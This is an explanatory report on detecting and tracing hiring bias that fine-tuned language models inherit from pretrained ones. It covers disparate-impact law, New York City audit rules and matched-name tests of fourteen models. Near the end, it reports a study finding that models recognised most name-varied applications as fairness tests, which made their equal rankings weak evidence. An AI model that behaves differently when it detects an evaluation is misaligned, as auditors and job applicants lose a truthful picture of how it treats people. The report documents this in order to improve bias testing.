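# Detecting and tracing bias that fine-tuned AI systems inherit from pretrained models

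## What does it mean for a fine-tuned system to inherit a bias?

Bias transfer is the persistence of a pretrained model's bias in a system adapted from it. A pretrained model is a general-purpose neural network trained on a very large dataset. Many tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or read medical scans start from one. Their builders adapt the model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If the finished tool treats women worse than men, the cause may be the original training, the adaptation or how people use the tool. Researchers call the pretrained model and its data "upstream", and the adapted system and its use "downstream".

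### Pretraining and the ways of adapting a model

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, the developer feeds in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights, batch by batch, to make the token that actually came next more probable. These adjustments teach the model grammar, but they also teach it associations between words. If "surgeon" appears with "he" more often than with "she", the model learns to make that pairing more probable, even though nobody labels the text or tells the model anything about surgeons or women.

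Developers now train models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's unusually full account of its own process, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents. The product is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training in following instructions. Post-training provides that training, partly by showing the model example answers and partly through preference tuning. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, explains that each item in preference tuning pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and that training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them. The preferences of whoever chooses the better answer enter the weights as well. Post-training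 uses much the same methods as an employer's fine-tuning, but the developer does it, for general purposes, before anyone downstream uses the model.

Downstream users often see little of this. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download the finished weights, but the developers do not release the training data. Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning its developer also released the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

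An employer can adapt a downloaded model in four main ways, which differ in how much of the original they keep. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write an adapted model as f(x) = vᵀg(x). Here g is most of the pretrained network, which turns an input x into a list of numbers called features. The head, v, is a small new last layer that computes a prediction as a weighted sum of those features.

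Training only the head leaves g unchanged. This takes the least compute of any method that involves training, and teams often use it to quickly check the quality of the pretrained features, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025). The head can change how much weight a feature gets but not what the feature contains, so a system built this way "simply inherits the frozen pretrained features", as Kumar and colleagues put it. For example, if pretraining has combined "assertive" and "male" in one feature, a head that uses that feature to detect assertiveness will also respond to "male", unless another feature lets it tell the two apart.

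Full fine-tuning updates every weight, g and v together. It optimises the same objective as training from scratch on the same data and differs only in its starting point, so anything a fully fine-tuned system inherits comes through that starting point. Training does not move everything away from that point evenly. In a simplified linear network, Kumar and colleagues show that fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the fine-tuning examples span, and leaves them at their pretrained values in every other direction. Real language models are not linear, but the argument suggests looking for what remains from pretraining among applicants unlike those in the employer's files.

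A third method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduces the number of weights to train. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and train a small correction BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a single square matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while a correction of rank 4 needs only 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. Because the correction is separate, anyone who has it can subtract it to recover the original model, which makes it easier to work out whether the pretrained model or the correction is responsible for a behavior.

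Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. The user writes instructions and the model tries to follow them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built screeners this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test for hiring bias, telling each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. These screeners weren't trained on an employer's data, so such data can't explain any bias they show, though the prompt's wording is still a choice. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), for instance, assigned models one of two detailed personas, one of which was a recruiter who relies on intuition under time pressure. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) treats prompting as a route for bias transfer separate from fine-tuning.

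### A résumé screener and where its bias could come from

A hypothetical employer has ten years of job applications on file, each marked with whether a manager invited the applicant to interview. The employer downloads a post-trained open-weight language model, adds a head that outputs a score from 0 to 100, and fine-tunes the model and head together on those applications. Recruiters read only the applications that score above a cut-off.

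Some employers have good reasons to work like this. Résumés are private, and a model that runs on the company's own machines keeps them there. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a proposal for résumé screening in Japan, gives this as one reason to use local open models. Small open-weight models are also cheap to run. Training on hiring records has commercial precedent too. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes its developers' own candidate-matching product, a specialised model trained on real hiring data.

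Suppose the screener passes over women more often than comparable men. One possible cause is the pretraining data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Khani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several flaws in such data, including misrepresenting people, as when stereotypes fill the text, and leaving them out. A model that was trained on very little text about nursing colleges in Nigeria may produce uninformative features for an applicant who studied at one, even when no stereotype is involved.

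Bias can also come from the general training a developer does after pretraining (post-training), even though the employer receives the result of both stages in a single file. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, isolate the effect of this later stage by comparing matched pairs of models, one only pretrained and the other also given instruction training. Post-training can also be quicker to repeat. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about nine days, while training the base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 graphics processors.

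Bias can also come from the employer's own files. The screener learns to predict whom managers invited, a stand-in for whom they should have invited. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this measurement bias. They distinguish it from representation bias, where the data contain too few examples of some group for the model to do well on it. If managers used to turn down mothers returning to work, fine-tuning will teach the screener to do the same, whatever the pretrained model was like.

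Chance can also produce a gap between groups. The random seed used in fine-tuning sets the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the new last layers (*Your fairness may vary*, 2021). Two runs on identical data with different seeds end at different weights, and two screeners with the same overall accuracy may make their mistakes on different people. To measure how much of the inequality between groups depends on the seed, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their seeds.

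Finally, how a model is used may contribute more to the problem than the model itself. If most applicants who score between 60 and 70 are women, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 creates a gap in selection rates between men and women without changing the model's weights. Recruiters can also create a gap by overruling the screener more readily for some applicants than for others, as can an employer who uses a tool trained on sales jobs to fill technical ones.

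These sources can combine, which makes "inherit" harder to define. Suppose managers have always favoured applicants who sound confident, and pretraining has placed men's résumés closer to "confident" than women's. The managers' preference and the pretrained association would each do less harm without the other, so there is no good way to single out one as the source of the bias.

### Bias in the model and bias in the decisions

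So far this report has used "bias" for both representational bias and outcome disparity. Representational bias is an association between a group and a trait in a model's internal states or word probabilities, whether or not it affects any decision. Outcome disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's decisions or error rates. Many researchers call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" bias, and *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes them by where the bias resides.

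A simple measure of representational bias compares two sentences:

log P("she is a surgeon") − log P("he is a surgeon")

A negative number means that the model gives the male version a higher probability. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed a version of this measure for BERT, an earlier language model that fills in hidden words. They hide the pronoun in a sentence like "he is a surgeon" and read off the probability of each candidate. Suppose "he" gets 0.08 and "she" gets 0.02. The difference in natural logs is −1.39. But the model may give "he" a higher probability at the start of any sentence, so they also hide the occupation and measure the probabilities again. If "he" now gets 0.20 and "she" 0.10, that general tendency accounts for −0.69. Subtracting it leaves −0.69, half of the original gap, as the part specific to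 surgeons.

For models that write text from left to right, researchers can score whole sentences. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare pairs of sentences that differ only in a trait, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. They subtract one sentence's log probability from the other's and average the differences over many pairs. They also adjust for length, since longer sentences tend to be less probable regardless of content. None of these scores is based on a decision about an applicant.

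A common measure of outcome disparity is the gap in true positive rates. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a system that guesses people's occupations from online biographies. For surgeons, the true positive rate is the share whom the system correctly labels as surgeons, and the gap is the women's rate minus the men's. If 60 of 100 qualified women and 75 of 100 qualified men clear the screener's cut-off, the gap is −15 percentage points. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the ratio of the two rates, which here would be 0.8. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) made equal true positive rates a formal criterion of fairness, with a stricter version that also requires equal false positive rates.

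In hiring, it is hard to establish who is "qualified". De-Arteaga and colleagues could check predicted occupations against biographies, which usually state the person's occupation. An employer has only its managers' past decisions. If it treats those as the truth, the gap measures the difference between groups in how often the screener accepts people the managers accepted, and leaves out every good woman whom a manager wrongly rejected. A screener that copied biased managers exactly would have a gap of zero. The disparate-impact test in US discrimination law avoids this problem by starting from selection rates, which can be calculated without knowing who was qualified.

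A disparity is inherited to the extent that it depends on a bias in the pretrained model. If that model were replaced with an equally capable one without the bias, while the employer's files, the training settings and the cut-off stayed the same, the disparity should shrink. Resemblance is weaker evidence of inheritance because the society that wrote the pretraining text also produced the hiring records. A screener might show the same stereotype as its pretrained model but have learned it entirely from the employer's files. Steed and colleagues call the claim that a pretrained model's stereotypical associations survive fine-tuning and do harm downstream the "bias transfer hypothesis". Experiments are needed to test whether it holds, and for which kinds of adaptation.

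### Detecting a bias and localising it

Detection means establishing whether there is a disparity. An auditor could do this for the screener with a list of decisions and the applicants' sex, without examining the model's internals. Localisation means finding where the disparity comes from, which may be a training stage, a set of internal states that carry the association, or a body of data from which the model learned it.

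Suresh and Guttag show why detection is not enough with a story about two colleagues who detect much the same problem but need different fixes. One, an engineer, finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. Her data has too few women, so collecting more pictures of them eases the problem. The other finds that his model rates female job candidates as less suitable, so he also collects more examples of women, but this changes nothing. His data contains human ratings that marked women down, and more ratings from the same source repeat the same judgement.

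With a pretrained model in the picture, the location of the cause also affects who is able to act on it.

| Source of the disparity | A repair aimed at the source | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Change the data and pretrain again | The model's developer; the employer can only switch models |
| Developer's later general training | Redo post-training with different examples | The developer; the employer could start from the base model, if one is available |
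| Employer's past decisions | Correct or replace the labels | The employer |
| Chance in training | Train several times and compare the runs | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| Cut-off or workflow | Move the cut-off, or change how recruiters use the scores | The employer |

The employer might suppress an inherited association during its own fine-tuning, even though the association came from the pretrained model, for example by adding a penalty when the screener relies on gendered words. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, object that this kind of repair is laborious because each new task may need its own fairness measure and its own data on who belongs to which group, which many users of pretrained models cannot supply. It also fixes only one screener, and every other firm that builds on the same weights still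 starts with the association. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that when people complained to the firm that had built the application, no mechanism existed even to communicate such harms to the model's provider.

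## How does a disparate-impact audit test a deployed system?

A disparate-impact audit compares how often a system selects people from different groups and checks whether chance could explain the difference. The method comes from US employment law. Under its disparate-impact theory, a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

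### The three steps of a claim

Disparate-impact theory began with a dispute at Duke Power, an electric company in North Carolina. The company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had held, and both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees who sued, although a lower court had found no intent to discriminate. The company had never seriously studied whether either requirement predicted job performance. A vice president testified that it had simply judged that the requirements would improve the workforce, but employees who had not finished high school or taken the tests were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

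The Court traced the disparity to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. Duke Power still had to justify hiring requirements that perpetuated the effects of that education, even though it had not run the schools.

Title VII now sets out a claim in three steps, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). The claimant first identifies a particular practice and proves that it causes a disparity. The proof is generally a statistical comparison, which the employer can criticise or answer with its own statistics, according to HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page on employment law. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice. That seems to suit a neural network, since nobody could challenge its billions of weights one at a time. The claimant has to show that using the screener causes the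 disparity, but does not have to explain why the screener behaves as it does.

The employer must then prove that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In 1989 the Supreme Court eased this burden in *Wards Cove* by requiring employers only to produce evidence of a business justification, which claimants then had to disprove. Congress put the burden of proof back on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A firm using the hypothetical résumé screener, trained on ten years of managers' decisions, could struggle to meet that burden. High accuracy at predicting whom managers invited shows that the screener imitates their decisions. To show that it picks good employees, the firm would need evidence such as a comparison of applicants' scores with their performance a year into the job.

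Even if the employer proves necessity, the claimant can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity. The employer must also have refused to use that alternative, as Didech (2022) notes in *The Extension of Disparate Impact Theory to White Men*. All three steps remain in the statute, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out, although federal enforcement began moving away from disparate impact in 2025.

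### Measuring the disparity

The basic quantity is the selection rate, and the impact ratio compares one group's rate with the highest:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 to guide their own enforcement. It has never been the legal definition of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has proposed rescinding the guidelines, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that rescission would not remove liability and statistical evidence would remain central in court.

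Suppose 1,000 white and 400 Black applicants send in résumés, and the screener advances 300 white and 84 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. At the white applicants' rate, 120 Black applicants would have advanced, 36 more than did.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so auditors also use a two-proportion significance test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of advancing, and measures how surprising the observed difference would then be. With x people selected out of n in each group, and p = x/n:

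p̂ = (x₁ + x₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p̂ is the overall selection rate, 384 ÷ 1,400, or about 27.4%. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and here it is about 2.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 9 points is 3.4 times as large, so z is about 3.4. If the groups had equal chances of selection, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 times in 10,000. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant when z is above about 2 or below about −2, which happens by chance roughly one time in twenty.

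The two measures can disagree, as they do in the second and third of these invented cases:

| Most selected group | Comparison group | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 30 of 100 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,700 of 10,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 4.2 |

With 150 applicants, a ratio of 0.73 fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. This doesn't show that the screener is unbiased, because the same rates across four times as many applicants would double z to about 2.1. With 20,000 applicants, chance is very unlikely to produce a three-point gap, but the gap easily passes the four-fifths rule. Deciding whether it matters requires judging its practical effect, which at this scale is 300 fewer people advancing.

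The impact ratio also makes a disparity look milder when a system accepts nearly everyone. If 98% of men and 96% of women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.98, even though women fail twice as often.

### How New York City audits hiring tools

New York City requires impact-ratio checks on hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

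According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks candidates by a total weighted 40% on the screener score and 60% on the interview rating would fall outside the law.

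For tools that select or reject people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. *The Rules of the City of New York* include a worked example in which 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. Black applicants have the lowest ratio by race, 0.84. Only one combined category, Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below four-fifths, at 0.789. But only seven of 17 women in that category advance, and one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

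An auditor could omit these women's impact ratio. The rules allow this for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the published summary justifies the exclusion and still gives the group's size and selection rate. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it makes the audit least informative about the smallest groups, which may also be the groups least discussed in a pretrained model's training data.

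A tool like the hypothetical screener gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scores above it. The city calls this share the scoring rate, and it replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

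But employers rarely interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

An audit's result also depends on the data used. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says an audit may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different kinds of job. Pooling enlarges the sample, but a disparity against women at one firm can cancel a disparity against men at another. Auditors must not infer anyone's race or sex, so the calculations exclude applicants who do not state theirs. The department sets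 no standard for statistical significance, and Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 can stay in use under this law, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes an objection that an audit made up only of impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. That describes the calculation fairly. The audit under Local Law 144 covers only the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which is showing a disparity. Whether the tool is job-related and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists are left to discrimination law. An impact ratio is therefore better used as a reason to investigate a tool than as proof that it discriminates.

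Few people seem to have investigated compliance closely. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies that published bias audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

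These potential breaches of the audit rules do not show that 17 tools discriminated. The findings on the 32 companies are also weak evidence about employers that never published an audit, which might well be worse. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. The department has since gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities.

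### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In a dispute over a written exam, a claimant might propose a different exam. With a model, an expert can train the alternatives and measure them. The expert might retrain the screener with another random seed or other settings, remove information such as the dates that reveal a career break, or fine-tune a different pretrained model on the same files. The alternative must serve the employer's needs about as well as the current practice does, as Manasturean explains in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article on the pending hiring-software case *Mobley v. Workday*. In practice the search amounts to this:

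choose the model with the highest impact ratio, among those whose performance ≥ current performance − tolerance

Title VII sets no numerical tolerance. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the alternative must apply the same rule to all applicants.

Swapping the pretrained model also provides some evidence of inheritance. Suppose that replacing only that model raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.88 with no loss of performance. If the increase is larger than the variation between random seeds, part of the disparity probably depended on the original model. But a claimant only needs the better ratio, and nobody in the case has to explain the improvement.

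The search can select a version that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose an employer trains 20 versions that all have the same true gap of 9 percentage points, and tests each on a fresh sample of 1,000 white and 400 Black applicants. The version with the smallest measured gap will show a gap of a little over 4 points on average, although it is no fairer than the others. The employer should therefore test the chosen version again, on applicants whose data weren't used to choose it.

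Removing information may also be less effective than expected. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and pronouns from the online biographies in their occupation study, gaps between men and women remained because other words in the biographies also indicated gender, and résumés contain many such words.

The measure of performance can also be biased. Suppose managers considered 100 men and 100 women and invited 30 men and 20 women, and ten of the women they turned down were good candidates. A screener that copies the managers matches all 200 decisions. A better screener that also accepts those ten women matches 190, or 95%. If the employer measures performance by agreement with past decisions and accepts no drop, it will reject the better screener. Data on job performance would help, but there is none for the ten women because the employer didn't hire them.

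Claimants usually don't have the model, the hiring files or the applicants' demographic data. Even employers may lack the demographic data, as Jin and colleagues point out. An employer that tries 50 versions of a model and finds no improvement has learned only about those 50, which may all start from pretrained models that learned from much the same text.

### Why the same result can have different causes

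Consider two firms whose screeners have different faults. Firm A downloads a pretrained model that associates colleges and clubs common on Black applicants' résumés with weaker candidates. Its managers' past decisions were fair, but fine-tuning did not remove the association. Firm B downloads a model without that association, but its managers used to turn down Black applicants more often than equally good white ones, and fine-tuning taught the screener to do the same. An auditor tests both screeners on the same 1,400 people:

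| | Source of the bias | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Pretraining | 300 of 1,000 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Firm B | Past hiring decisions | 300 of 1,000 | 84 of 400 | 0.70 | 3.4 |

The auditor would see every column except the one for the source. The impact ratio and z depend only on how many people from each group applied and how many advanced, so two systems with the same four counts get the same result, whatever happened in training. The two systems may still reject different people. Firm A's screener might turn down mostly graduates of historically Black colleges, and Firm B's mostly people from neighbourhoods that its managers avoided.

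The repairs are different too: Firm A needs another pretrained model, and Firm B needs to correct its hiring records.

A third firm could produce the same counts with neither fault if its Black applicants happened to have less relevant experience for the job. Matched applications, identical except for a signal of race such as a name, can help separate that case from unequal treatment of equal candidates, but Firms A and B might both fail such a test. A bigger audit wouldn't distinguish Firm A from Firm B either. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would rise from 3.4 to about 10.8 for both firms, which would make each disparity more certain without showing its cause.

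## What do matched-application tests of language models find?

A matched-application test compares decisions on applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. In the largest recent test of language models in hiring, the race gaps were at most about three percentage points, and most of the newer models slightly favoured Black applicants. But the size and direction of a gap depend on the model, the question and the wording of the job posting.

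### How the method works

Economists developed matched-application tests to study employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name and a distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

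A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice. Kline and colleagues therefore randomised schools, work histories and layouts, so that those differences averaged out over thousands of applications. With a language model, a tester can submit exactly the same text twice, in separate requests, and change only the name. The estimate is then:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White-named applicant advances, and c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. Pairs with identical decisions cancel out. To check whether chance could explain the gap, testers often use McNemar's test, which calculates (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c). If names made no difference on average, the result would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty.

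Unlike a low impact ratio, a consistent gap between matched applications cannot reflect differences in experience, so it must come from the name.

However, the test measures only the response to what the tester varies. A screener that ignores names but marks down graduates of historically Black colleges would pass a name test, because both versions of each application list the same college. The test also doesn't count how many real applicants lose out. In *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark covering hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe their test as a screen to run before deployment and note that a compliance audit needs impact ratios from real applicants.

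Testers also need many pairs or repeated runs, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. One commercial model that Morla and colleagues tested returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated, identical requests. Even when no group is treated differently, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two. Morla and colleagues missed this in their first draft. They compared the spread between six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity.

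### The audit of fourteen models

In June 2026 Gao and colleagues published a matched test of fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero.

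Across 24,024 pairs, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (McNemar's statistic is about 186). Gao and colleagues call this larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' own headline figure for employers is 2.1 points, so the model's gap was roughly the same as the employers'.

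None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, and two more did so by margins that lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models in this comparison favoured women. A selection of the results, in percentage points:

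| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

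*Not distinguishable from zero.

Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap, but it advanced about 42% of candidates, so its impact ratio is about 0.93. The gender gap in Claude 3 Haiku is more serious. That model advanced only about a quarter of candidates, which puts men's impact ratio at roughly 0.8.

An applicant could lose an interview because of their name even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions on the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but these decisions favored Black and White names almost equally often.

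The trend over time is less certain than the individual gaps, because only one model dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training changed the direction of the bias, but their audit did not test this. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from matched pairs of models, in which instruction training amplified both an advantage for Black and female candidates and a penalty for disabled ones.

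### What happens when a supplier changes the model

Suppose an employer built its screener by prompting GPT-3.5-turbo, then moved to GPT-4o-mini and later to GPT-5.4-mini. Even with the same prompt, job postings and applicants, the screener could have gone from favouring White names to favouring Black names to having no measurable preference. Newer models don't always have smaller gaps. GLM-5.1, the most recent model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

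Fine-tuning on the employer's own files gives some protection, because the fine-tuned weights stay fixed until someone trains a replacement. But if the employer fine-tunes a new pretrained model on the same files, the new version may have a different bias. Gao and colleagues tested prompted models, so their results can't be used to predict how different it would be.

Customers may not know that the model has changed. When Morla and colleagues repeated their test in August 2026, the service they used let them choose a tier of model but did not report which version it ran. An annual audit of a hiring tool could therefore describe a model that the tool no longer uses. It makes sense to repeat the matched test whenever the supplier changes the model, and to record the exact version.

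### How the design of a test changes its result

The same model can favour different groups on different questions. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* compares male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and there GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. All five models in that study gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%.

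Part of that salary gap came from wording, because the male versions included adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions included adjectives such as "empathetic". A follow-up on 300 résumés used the same descriptions for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert.

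*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether question format explains such conflicts. Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench (2026) had found that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 12 profiles from each field under 40 different names and sent 40,726 requests to five current models. Each request asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applications.

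They found no reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. A larger follow-up sample ruled out all but a very small penalty for Black names in hiring rankings. The lending and triage samples were too small to rule out larger penalties.

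The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as the names did. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake a preference for the first position for racial bias.

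Vohra and Ravikiran almost reported a false result. In a check with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. But that check's schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

Models may also respond to being tested. They always ranked four applications equal when only the name differed, but they did the same when only a detail such as a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of the sets with different names as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the sets that mixed strong and weak applications, which are more like a real shortlist. Ties between otherwise identical applications are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real candidates.

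The wording of a job posting can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open-weight models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They stated the candidate's gender or race outright instead of using a name. To test for gender bias, they wrote 20 postings in "agentic" language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, with words such as "collaborative". Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic postings and 7.53 for the communal ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The wording changed women's scores by about half a point more than men's.

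For race, they wrote 20 pairs of postings with the same job title. One version in each pair emphasised equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The average scores were:

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity posting | Cultural-fit posting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

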